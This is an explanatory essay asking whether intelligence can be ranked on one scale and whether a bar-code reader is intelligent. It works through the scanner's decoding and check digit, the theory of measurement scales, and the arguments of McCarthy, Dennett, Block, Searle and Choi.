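# Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and whether a bar-code reader is intelligent

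## The two questions and how a bar-code reader works

Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "intelligence" for an ability, or a loose family of abilities, to do with reasoning, learning, solving problems and reaching goals, but they disagree about which of these a thing must have to be intelligent. The bar-code reader at a supermarket checkout meets some definitions that require very little, but not those that require learning, understanding or competence across many kinds of task.

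A separate dispute is whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. People often speak as though it can when they ask whether a chatbot is smarter than a student, or in what year machines will overtake people. Critics reply that no such scale exists, and that people, animals and machines have many abilities in different mixtures. Both disputes have practical consequences, since lawmakers have to specify which devices an AI law covers, and forecasters have to specify what level "human-level" AI would reach.

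The bar-code reader is a good test case because engineers designed every step it takes, so nobody disputes how it works. Any disagreement about whether it is intelligent is therefore about the meaning of "intelligent", whereas disagreements about the intelligence of an octopus or a language model are partly about what is going on inside it.

### From light to digits

A bar-code reader senses a printed pattern of bars, turns it into digits by a fixed rule and reports the result. Symbol Technologies' *Optical scanners* (2005), a patent from a scanner manufacturer, describes the common laser type. A lens focuses a laser beam to a spot that is ideally no wider than the narrowest bar or space, and the scanner sweeps this spot in a line across the label. White spaces reflect more light than black bars, and a photodetector turns the reflected light into an electrical signal that rises and falls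 with it. A circuit then finds the edges, where the signal jumps between dark and light, and produces a signal with only two levels, in which the length of each stretch corresponds to the width of a bar or space.

The meaning of those widths depends on the code. The Universal Product Code, which shops use worldwide, represents twelve digits. Each digit consists of two bars and two spaces, each one to four units wide, which together always fill seven units. In the left half of the label, a 6 is a space of one unit, a bar of one, a space of one and a bar of four, while a 3 is a space of one, a bar of four, a space of one and a bar of one. Because the total width is fixed, the reader needs only the proportions, so it works on labels of any size, as EBSCO's *Bar codes* notes. Extra bars mark the two ends and the middle. The reader can also scan a packet upside down. The black bars of each digit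 add up to an odd number of units in the left half and an even number in the right half, so whether the odd or even totals come first shows the direction of the scan. The reader then looks up each set of four widths in a table to find the digit.

The last of the twelve digits is a check digit. It carries no information about the product, and the reader can recompute it from the other eleven. The rule in *How to calculate a check digit manually*, from GS1, the organisation that assigns the numbers, is to multiply the eleven digits alternately by 3 and by 1, add the results, and subtract the sum from the nearest multiple of ten that is equal or higher. On the label 036000291452, the digits in the odd positions are 0, 6, 0, 2, 1 and 5, which sum to 14, and 3 × 14 = 42. The first five digits in the even positions are 3, 0, 0, 9 and 4, which sum to 16. The total is 58, and 60 − 58 = 2, which matches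 the final digit. If a smudge turned the 6 into a 5, the total would be 55 and the computed check digit would be 5 instead of 2, so the reader would reject the scan.

The check catches every error in a single digit. It also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits, but misses a swap of two digits that differ by five. With the weights 3 and 1, for example, a 1 followed by a 6 adds 3 × 1 + 6 = 9 to the sum, and a 6 followed by a 1 adds 3 × 6 + 1 = 19. The check uses only the last digit of the sum, which is the same in both cases, so it misses the swap. The reader handles only the number. When the check succeeds, the reader passes the number to a computer, which finds the product and its price.

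Dirt and bad printing can add false edges or shift real ones, and a single wrong edge may spoil the decoding. To handle such errors, a design patented by Symbol Technologies records the strength of each edge, so that the decoder can go over the same scan again with a different noise threshold, discarding weak edges or restoring them. This is more than a plain lookup. Some might call it testing hypotheses about what is on the label, though a stricter observer would object that the engineers fixed the procedure in advance and that trying several thresholds on one scan is far from learning.

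### Three questions inside one

"How intelligent is a bar-code reader?" combines three questions: whether the device has any intelligence, how much it has, and whether "how much" has one answer. Athletic ability shows why these questions are separate. A weightlifter and a marathon runner both have it, and a coach can state how much each has, in kilograms for the weightlifter and minutes for the runner. But there may be no answer to which of them is more athletic, and more measuring would not settle it.

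Whether a thing has any intelligence depends on the facts about it and on the definition. A thin definition, such as using information to reach a goal, includes simple devices like bar-code readers and thermostats. The computer scientist John McCarthy was prepared to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. A thick definition excludes such devices because it requires more, such as learning, understanding or breadth. Breadth is an old requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do certain things as well as people or better but would fail at others, because their parts need "some special adaptation for every particular action", whereas reason is "a universal instrument". A bar-code reader closely fits this description, since it decodes labels faster than any person and does nothing else.

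Some apparent disagreements about whether a bar-code reader is intelligent are about how much intelligence it has. A person who calls it unintelligent may mean that it has none of the relevant ability, or only that it has so little that calling it intelligent would mislead, as people say that there is no water in a desert. Someone who defends a thin definition of intelligence can agree that the bar-code reader has very little of the ability, but must reject the claim that it has none.

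### What a single scale has to deliver

A single scale is one ordering that ranks any two intelligent things, however unlike, as more, less or equally intelligent. The ordering has to be consistent, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. According to *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist's first requirement for measurement was a relation that is transitive in this way and also asymmetrical, meaning that if A exceeds B, then B does not exceed A. The choice of scale must also not be arbitrary. If another, equally reasonable scale reverses the ranking of two things, then the ranking depends more on somebody's choice of scale than on the things themselves.

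Some quite natural rules violate consistency. Suppose that one agent counts as more intelligent than another when it does better on most tests, and that A, B and C take three tests. They finish in the order A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the ranking is circular.

Scales also differ in how much information their numbers carry. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified them on this basis, and *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard examples. An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An interval scale also gives the size of differences. On the Celsius scale,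 the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30. But its zero is a convention, so ratios are meaningless, and 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, which have a different ratio. A ratio scale, such as a scale of length or the Kelvin scale of temperature, has a zero that marks the absence of the quantity. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter is only about a tenth higher.

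Calling something "twice as intelligent" as something else therefore requires a ratio scale, as does claiming that machine intelligence grows by some fixed percentage a year. Ordinary tests do not obviously provide one. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's classification, which lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, the latter with a question mark. A standard score restates a result as a distance from the average of a group. IQ is a standard score, and test designers set its average at 100 by convention, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

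According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of measurement have disagreed about whether psychological attributes can be measured at all. *Representational Measurement Theory* accepts that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but argues that critics were wrong to infer that sound psychological measurement is impossible. In any case, defenders of a single scale of intelligence need only an ordinal one, so showing that "twice as intelligent" is nonsense does not refute someone who claims only that one thing is more intelligent than another.

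Agents can still be compared without a single scale. A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The most cautious way to build one is by dominance, where one agent ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every ability considered and better in at least one. Three imaginary agents with marks in two abilities show how this works.

| Agent | Arithmetic | Reading |
|---|---|---|
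| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

A dominates B, but dominance doesn't rank C against either of them. Adding up the marks ranks all three, with A on 14, C on 12 and B on 9. But if reading counts double, C beats A by 21 to 20, and if arithmetic counts triple, B beats C by 19 to 18. No positive weights put B above A. Adding also assumes more about the marks than dominance does. If the reading marks are only ordinal, C's 9 could as well be a 12, and C would then beat A even with equal weights. A would still dominate B under any renumbering that kept the order within each ability.

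This caution has a drawback when we compare humans with a bar-code reader. If decoding bars counts as an ability, the reader beats every human at it, so no human dominates the reader. Dominance then leaves unranked the pair that most people would find easiest to rank. Someone who favours partial orders can leave bar decoding off the list of abilities, or can rank one agent above another whenever it scores higher under every reasonable set of weights. Either way, somebody has to judge which abilities matter or which weights are reasonable, and critics of the single scale distrust such judgements.

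### Four combinations

Whether a bar-code reader is intelligent and whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale are logically independent questions. A definition of intelligence settles which things are intelligent, but not whether they can be ranked in a single order. All four combinations of answers are consistent, though it is harder to find someone who clearly holds each one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use an undemanding definition of intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, and deny that any non-arbitrary single scale exists. By that definition, the bar-code reader is intelligent if reading labels correctly counts as one of its goals.

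| | There is a single scale | There is no single scale |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is intelligent | The reader sits near the bottom of a scale that also ranks people. | The reader has a little intelligence of a narrow sort, and many pairs of intelligent things have no ranking (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, by implication). |
| The reader is not intelligent | Intelligence begins at some threshold, such as the ability to learn, and everything past the threshold has a rank. | Intelligence begins at some threshold, and the things past it have mixtures of ability that no one ranking captures. |

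Some other views answer only one of the two questions. Descartes's account of reason as a universal instrument implies that a bar-code reader is not intelligent, but the passage leaves open whether one reasoning being can have more reason than another. Universal intelligence, a measure that averages an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, ranks agents in a single order. It implies that a bar-code reader is intelligent only if any score above zero counts as intelligence.

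The two choices are logically independent, but one can make the other easier to defend. If C is removed from the table of marks, dominance alone orders the other two agents. Similarly, a thick definition of intelligence leaves fewer and more similar things to compare, so a single scale is more likely to fit them. A thin definition includes thermostats, bats and chess programs, and a defender of the single scale must then find a non-arbitrary place for each. Evidence that a single scale fits human beings would help only a little with that.

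## The case that a bar-code reader is intelligent

The claim that a bar-code reader is intelligent has no known author. It follows from thin definitions of intelligence, and people who adopt one commit themselves to the claim whether or not they have considered it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig come close to it in an exercise in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where they ask students to what extent supermarket bar-code scanners are instances of AI, but the exercise does not assert that they are. In the trade, RFID Journal's *Intelligent reader* reserves the term for a reader that can filter data, execute commands and do much of what a personal computer does, which excludes an ordinary reader.

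The argument itself is short:

1. Anything that uses information to reach a goal is intelligent to some degree.
2. A bar-code reader uses information, since it works out a number from reflected light.
3. It does so to reach a goal, which is to report the number on the label correctly.
4. Therefore, a bar-code reader is intelligent to some degree.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first is a definition, so no experiment could refute it, but a critic can argue that it misdescribes what people mean by "intelligent", or that it covers things too varied to be worth grouping under one name. The second is hard to deny, because the bar-code reader's output changes with the label in front of it. The third is the easiest to challenge, because it is not obvious that the goal belongs to the device.

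Another argument for calling a bar-code reader intelligent is that it does work that takes intelligence when people do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described AI as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Before bar codes, cashiers read prices and typed them in, and a child who learns to read twelve digits aloud without a mistake has learned something intellectual. However, the encyclopedia points out that Minsky's definition leaves open whether an act that indicates intelligence in a person also indicates it in a machine. A person who can read digits can usually do many other things, so reading them is evidence of broader ability in a person but not in a bar-code reader.

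### The reader under three textbook definitions

McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence in *Basic Questions* as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This excludes strength, reach and good eyesight. In a bar-code reader, the laser and lens only gather light, and the computation starts when the circuit finds the edges of the bars and the decoder turns their widths into digits. If reporting the right number is a goal in the world, the reader has the computational part of the ability to achieve it.

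McCarthy was more cautious than his definition suggests. He attributed intelligence to people, many animals and "some machines", and he admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He also rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a given machine is intelligent. In his view intelligence involves many mechanisms, only some of which programmers understood, and a program that performs impressively using only those is "somewhat intelligent". Reading a bar code certainly needs only understood mechanisms, but whether the performance is impressive is a matter of taste.

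Russell and Norvig build their textbook around the agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A rational agent chooses the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in. A bar-code reader's photodetector is a sensor, and its data line can count as an actuator. Suppose the reader gains one point for each correct number and loses ten for each wrong one. Rejecting a scan that fails the check digit is then the rational choice, because a second sweep takes almost no time.

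So the bar-code reader passes, but Russell and Norvig would attach little importance to that. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They treat the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They place AI at the end of the engineering spectrum where artifacts have considerable computing resources and face nontrivial decisions, and the bar-code reader is far from that end.

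*What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a section of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, puts the case most boldly. It argues that nobody can fake intelligence, because "acting intelligently is being intelligent". A film can show a fake tsunami that gets nobody wet, but on this view a machine that gives intelligent answers on any topic has real intelligence, however its makers achieved it. This answers the common objection that a bar-code reader only imitates intelligence, because if its behaviour is intelligent, then so is the reader.

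Poole and Mackworth say that an agent acts intelligently when its actions suit its circumstances and goals, when it is flexible as environments and goals change, when it learns from experience, and when it chooses well within the limits of its perception and computing power. A bar-code reader's actions suit its one goal, and it copes well with its limits. It is flexible only in that it can read upside-down packets and try another noise threshold after a bad scan, and it does not learn. An account that defines intelligence by behaviour can therefore still be hard to satisfy.

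### McCarthy's thermostat and Dennett's stance

The fullest defence of mental language for simple devices is McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It concerns beliefs and goals more than intelligence, though McCarthy thought that most machines capable of solving problems have beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, but that a legitimate ascription can be almost useless. An ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

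McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't need to understand the concept of "too cold", because the sentence that describes its belief is in our language.

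McCarthy conceded that engineers can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs or a goal to it, and that he made the claim partly as a provocation. Still, he found the description useful because the three beliefs and the goal stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms. He also found it helpful for repairs. When the upstairs of his own house grew too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

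The bar-code reader fits this pattern closely. We can ascribe to it beliefs such as "the label reads 036000291452" or "there is no readable label", and the goal of reporting the number. Its beliefs can be false, because the check digit does not detect a swap of a neighbouring 1 and 6. If the till shows the wrong product, a technician might ask whether the reader got the number wrong or the shop's database listed the wrong item for the right number, and would check a different machine in each case. The reader has a hundred billion possible beliefs, compared with the thermostat's three, but they are all of one kind, and a device with more of them would only read longer labels.

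McCarthy proposed criteria for judging whether a set of ascribed beliefs is acceptable as a whole. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change reasonably as information comes in, and lead to behaviour that makes sense given the system's goals. The set should also contain no more beliefs than are needed to account for the behaviour. Complexity is not one of the criteria. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to a car, although a car is more complex than a thermostat.

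In Philosophy Now, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance as the strategy of interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs, desires and rationality, and he listed the thermostat among the things we can treat this way. The alternative for an artifact is the design stance, in which we predict what it will do from what its designers made it to do. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, we adopt the intentional stance because it yields correct predictions and no other stance would work so well.

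By that standard the reader does poorly, at least for an engineer, because the design stance already predicts everything it does. A cashier who knows nothing about photodetectors does better with the intentional stance. The cashier thinks the reader "wants" a clear view of the label and "can't see" it on a crumpled packet, so he flattens the packet, and the label scans. But it would be strange if the reader had beliefs when the cashier held it and lost them when the engineer picked it up.

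Whether that is a real difficulty depends on what a belief is. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views. On the realist view, whether someone has a belief is an internal fact that observers can guess at, like whether they have a virus. On the view he called interpretationism, it is more like whether someone has style or talent. A realist can find some support in the bar-code reader too, since an engineer can open it and find the circuit that holds the twelve digits. The realist may still refuse to call that stored number a belief, but must then say what else a belief needs.

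### Cells and plants

The biologist Michael Levin holds a version of the thin view. He treats cognition as competence in reaching goals, found in many materials and at many sizes. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, describe his continuum, which runs from cells and tissues through whole organisms and collectives to engineered systems and artificial agents. They value it mainly as a method that lets researchers map what each system can do instead of defending a line between systems with minds and systems without them. Researchers can use it without concluding that every system that adapts has a mind.

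The behaviour of simple organisms makes it less odd to call a bar-code reader intelligent. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it chemically compares the concentration of food with that of a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it follows a crooked path towards food. A Venus flytrap usually snaps shut only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, which keeps it from closing on raindrops. Both use a brief memory to distinguish what matters to them from what does not.

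If these organisms have a small degree of cognition, it is awkward to deny any to a bar-code reader, which can recover twelve digits from a smudged label. Ordinary opinion gives little guidance. Poole and Mackworth note that some people might call worms, insects or bacteria intelligent, and that more would say the same of dogs, whales or monkeys. The comparison with bacteria also counts against the bar-code reader in one respect, because finding food matters to a bacterium, which dies if it fails, whereas nothing good or bad happens to the device when it misreads a label.

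### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, dispenses with goals and beliefs and offers a number. The intelligence density of a system is

log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is its description length, the number of bits needed to specify its program and data. The logarithm turns N into bits as well, so that eight possible outputs count as 3 and sixteen as 4. A system scores highly when a short mechanism produces many different answers.

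Outputs count as independent only if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. Choi states this condition using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The shortest program for one output must stay about as long even when the other output is available. A pseudo-random number generator can produce an endless stream of different outputs, but they fail this condition because each number determines the next.

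We can count the reader's outputs only if they are independent. Without the check digit there are 10¹¹ codes, and if we pick two at random, knowing one doesn't help us write down the other. Some pairs are not independent. For example, 03600029145 and 03600029146 differ by one, so "add one" is a very short description of the second given the first. Choi grants that independence comes in degrees and leaves that refinement for later. His main example has the same weakness, because he treats all the results of multiplication as independent, though anyone who knows that 123 × 456 is 56,088 can get 124 × 456 by adding 456. We make the same simplification for the reader if we count all 10¹¹ codes.

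The logarithm of 10¹¹ to base 2 is about 36.5. The description length varies with the design, but if the decoding program is 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) long, the density is 36.5 / 10,000, or about 0.0037. A stored table that lists all 10¹¹ possible codes separately, at 37 bits an entry, takes up 3.7 trillion bits, and its density is only about one hundred-billionth. Both devices give the same answers, but the table's description is 370 million times as long.

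| System | Description length (bits) | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR gate (Choi) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Table of one-digit products (Choi) | 567 | 6.3 | 0.011 |
| Bar-code decoder (assumed length) | 10,000 | 36.5 | 0.0037 |
| Stored table of all bar codes | 3.7 trillion | 36.5 | 0.00000000001 |

The XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has a much higher density than the reader. Choi says that it also has a higher density than a human brain on a single fixed task. He compares density to temperature, because a small flame is hotter than a large room but contains far less heat. So the figure of 0.0037 does not tell us how intelligent the reader is overall.

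Choi gives more weight to what happens as the task grows. In his terms, a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while its density rises without limit. Long multiplication qualifies because some 667 bits of rules and tables handle numbers of any length. The XOR gate only ever has two inputs, so Choi classes it as computing without knowing. A bar-code reader built for twelve-digit labels is limited in the same way, so on this account it has a positive intelligence density but does not know its domain.

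This verdict depends on a small design detail, the instruction to stop at twelve digits. If the decoder reads digits one at a time in a loop, removing that instruction lets the same program read labels of any length. Its density then passes 1 at about 3,000 digits and keeps rising, so the device now "knows" its domain. Choi treats the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once as an engineering constraint that does not count against the algorithm inside, and the same reasoning could surely apply to the scanner's twelve-digit limit.

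A worse problem is that Choi's definition seems to have a counterexample. Choi says the definition would fail if someone found a system whose density grows without limit but which no one would call intelligent, and that he is not aware of one. A program that copies its input to its output seems to be such a system. It is tiny, it handles text of any length, and its copies of unrelated texts are independent of each other, so it knows the domain of copying by Choi's definition. A bar-code reader is close to this case, since it mostly re-expresses a label in another form. Choi's measure usefully separates a rule from a stored list, but a positive score on it is weak evidence of intelligence.

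### From the reader to the brain by small steps

The best argument for the thin view is that engineers could turn a bar-code reader into something most people would call intelligent through a series of small improvements, and that it is hard to say which of them would add intelligence to a device that had none.

One improvement would let a bar-code reader fill in a digit it cannot read. If a smudge hides the 6 in 036000291452, the remaining digits, weighted by 3 and 1 alternately, add up to 42. The total must be a multiple of ten and the missing digit is multiplied by 3, so the digit must be 6, which brings the total to 60. A pupil who worked this out would get credit for reasoning. Further improvements would let the device read printed numerals, then handwriting, then whole pages, and finally answer questions about what it had read. A modern AI model is at the far end of this series. Someone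 who says that intelligence begins at a particular step needs a reason for choosing that step and not the one next to it.

A series of small steps shows only that the boundary of intelligence would be vague or partly a matter of choice. A bar-code reader could still lie well outside that boundary, just as midnight is not even slightly day, although no particular minute separates day from night. To show that the reader has some intelligence, a defender of the argument has to claim that intelligence comes in degrees, however small, as mass does when even a grain of sand has some, although nobody would call it heavy.

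Critics can also reply that one of the steps is special, usually learning, because an animal's behaviour changes with experience while the reader's rules never change. But learning can also be broken into small steps. With only a few more lines of program, a reader could remember which noise threshold had worked on the last hundred labels and start with that one next time. It would then have learned something from experience. If that is enough for intelligence, an intelligent reader differs very little from an unintelligent one. Otherwise, critics need to draw another line within learning and give a reason for it.

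McCarthy's practical advice was to stop looking for a threshold. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time and declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", because the machines of his day had some of these qualities and lacked others. A researcher who follows him can ask what a device does with information and how well, without first settling whether it is intelligent. This is a good reason to use a thin definition in research, but it doesn't show that the definition captures what most people mean by "intelligence".

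### Stones, rivers and cisterns

A definition of intelligence that includes bar-code readers may include everything. We could say a stone has the goal of staying where it is, and that it reliably achieves this goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher John Searle's remark that water flowing downhill seems to seek the line of least resistance ingeniously. Hilary Putnam gave the most general form of this worry in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. If he is right, a wall would be running the bar-code reader's program, given suitable labels for the states of its molecules.

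McCarthy's demand for economy excludes the stone. A stone does not change or do anything, so there is no behaviour for a belief to explain, and the most economical set of beliefs is the empty one. Choi relies on independence to exclude the wall and the river. Relabelling a wall's states afterwards creates no new outputs, because each state already follows from the one before. A river responds in almost the same way to every slope, and its flow at 31 degrees is easy to predict from its flow at 30. The reply about the wall is convincing, but the one about the river is less so, since an equally strict standard would also disqualify neighbouring bar codes and neighbouring products in multiplication.

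A better way to exclude the river is to ask whether it can make a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dry ice held against a thermostat's sensor makes the thermostat turn on the furnace in a warm room. The thermostat then represents the room as cold when it isn't. A smudge can similarly cause a bar-code reader to misread a code. Each device has an internal state that is supposed to match something outside it but can fail to. Water that gets trapped in a hollow has made no mistake, because no part of the stream represented the shape of the hill.

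The thin definition excludes some things, but it still counts many as intelligent. The float in a lavatory cistern rises with the water and shuts the valve at the right level, and a leaking float gives a false reading. By this standard, the cistern uses information to reach a goal, and that information can be wrong. A defender of the thin definition has to accept that the cistern is intelligent too, and can say only that it is even less intelligent than the bar-code reader. Many people will find this reason enough to reject the first premise.

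### Whose goal is it?

The other main objection concerns the third premise. The shop wants correct prices and the manufacturer wants to sell scanners, but on this view the reader has no goal of its own. It only serves theirs, as a corkscrew serves the person opening a bottle.

The corkscrew is easy to exclude because it uses no information and so fails the second premise. Explaining why the reader's goal should count as its own is harder. One reply is that a goal's origin does not matter. A new cashier also takes over the shop's goal of charging correct prices, and human beings got many of their goals from natural selection. But the cashier adopted the goal and can abandon it by resigning, and people can reflect on their evolved goals and act against some of them. The reader and the bacterium can do none of this, though the bacterium, unlike the reader, can die.

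Interpretationists say that having a goal just means that treating the thing as having one predicts what it does. On this view, the bar-code reader has the goal of reporting numbers, and there is no further fact about whether it really has that goal. The reader's behaviour gives this some support. When a scan fails the check, the reader tries another threshold or sweeps again until a number passes, rather than stopping or reporting a guess. When we decide whether an animal is trying to do something, a large part of what we look for is whether it persists in different ways until a condition is met.

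Someone who is not an interpretationist can defend the third premise with McCarthy's definition, which refers only to "the computational part" of an ability to achieve goals and does not require the goals to belong to whatever does the computing. But if the goal is the shop's, the ability to achieve it arguably belongs to the shop too, meaning the staff, tills, database and scanners working together. The bar-code reader would then be part of something intelligent, as a retina is part of a person, and people do not usually call a retina intelligent.

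## The case that a bar-code reader is not intelligent

Some people deny that a bar-code reader is intelligent because of how it produces its answers. Others say that the numbers mean nothing to it, that it never learns, or that the intelligence belongs to the engineers who designed it. Each objection relies on a thick definition of intelligence, and each also excludes other things, including some that most people would call intelligent.

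### Answers from a stored table

Poole and Mackworth's claim that acting intelligently is being intelligent has a well-known counterexample. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through all these conversations and stores those in which one party's replies are always sensible. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

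The machine only looks up its replies. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on for the hour. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant capable of thought or reason, not cleverer than somebody else.

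Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each turn, fifty turns would allow 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A defender of behavioural tests can therefore argue that any real machine that passed would have to work out its replies in some other way, so passing would be good evidence of intelligence. Block's conclusion still holds, because it is about what intelligence is, not how to detect it.

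The bar-code reader is not much like Block's machine. The reader's table lists only the ten digits, and its program combines them by a rule that covers a hundred billion codes, most of which no programmer ever thought about. Block's machine is more like the stored table of every possible code, which scores badly on Choi's intelligence density.

Two of Block's comparisons fit the bar-code reader better. A two-way radio gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but it only passes on that person's intelligence. A man called Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Block argued that the more a performance echoes the intelligence of another system, the less we can learn from it about the performer. Somebody assigned the number on a label to a product and somebody else printed it,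 and the bar-code reader passes it on much as the radio passes on a voice. Still, a child who reads a letter aloud to her grandfather also passes on someone else's words, and reading takes some intelligence. So although the number isn't the bar-code reader's own work, recovering it from a smudged label may still take some ability.

An obvious objection to Block is that his reasoning would make every designed machine unintelligent. He replied that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced it. But if his conversation machine makes a pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun. Block also did not require a machine to process information as people do. He thought that Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked on different principles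 would be intelligent, and that denying this would be chauvinism.

According to Block, the conversation machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has to do with applying abstract principles. He admitted that he could not say much more than that. This is enough for his purpose, since one clear counterexample refutes a definition, but it does not settle whether a bar-code reader is intelligent, because the bar-code reader does have a general rule, though a very simple one. Block would surely have classed it with the toaster, but his paper gives no test of richness that the bar-code reader fails.

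### Digits that mean nothing to the reader

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no machine understands anything merely because it runs the right program. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He becomes so good at this that people outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. One reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he would still not understand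 Chinese.

A clerk in such a room could do the bar-code reader's job. He would measure the bars on a strip of paper, look up the digits, do the sum for the check digit and pass out the number, without learning what product it stood for. Unlike the bar-code reader, he would at least know what a number is.

Searle denied that such devices understand even a little. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all, and that his car and adding machine understood nothing, just as he understood no Chinese. He thought people were speaking metaphorically when they said an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that they talk this way because tools are extensions of our purposes. He rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs because, he said, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so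 a theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument, but he also objected that if thermostats have beliefs, then minds are everywhere and nobody can use the theory to distinguish a mind from a liver.

Searle's argument is about understanding, so it counts against the bar-code reader's intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding. Someone who defines intelligence as the use of information to reach goals can accept everything Searle says about the room and still call the reader intelligent. Combined with his argument, the requirement of understanding also implies that no computer is intelligent merely because of the program it runs, even if it outperforms people at everything they do. Searle did not object to thinking machines as such, since he counted human beings as machines and allowed that an artifact with the same causal powers as a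 brain could think.

The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly said that he lacked many specialised skills but nothing essential to being a rational agent, whereas even the most advanced computers did lack something essential. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". An encyclopedia has it only in a derived form, because its sentences are about things only through the practices of the people who write and read it. On this view, the bar-code reader's digits are about products in the same derived way, while a cashier's thoughts are about products without depending on such practices.

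Dennett replied with an even simpler device, the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the detector into a state, Q, and the machine then accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into state Q, which people call a mistake. But only the intentions of its makers and users, and nothing inside the device, make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, so such machines could not tell the two coins apart. If someone ships the detector to Panama and a firm there chooses it to accept quarter-balboas, state Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though the device has not changed.

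Searle and Dretske could accept all of this as a clear case of borrowed meaning. Dennett argued that the meaning of human thoughts is borrowed too. He imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. The robot would have to make its own plans, but its purposes would all come from the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett thought we are in the robot's position, because natural selection built our ancestors to preserve their genes, and our thoughts get their meaning from that purpose.

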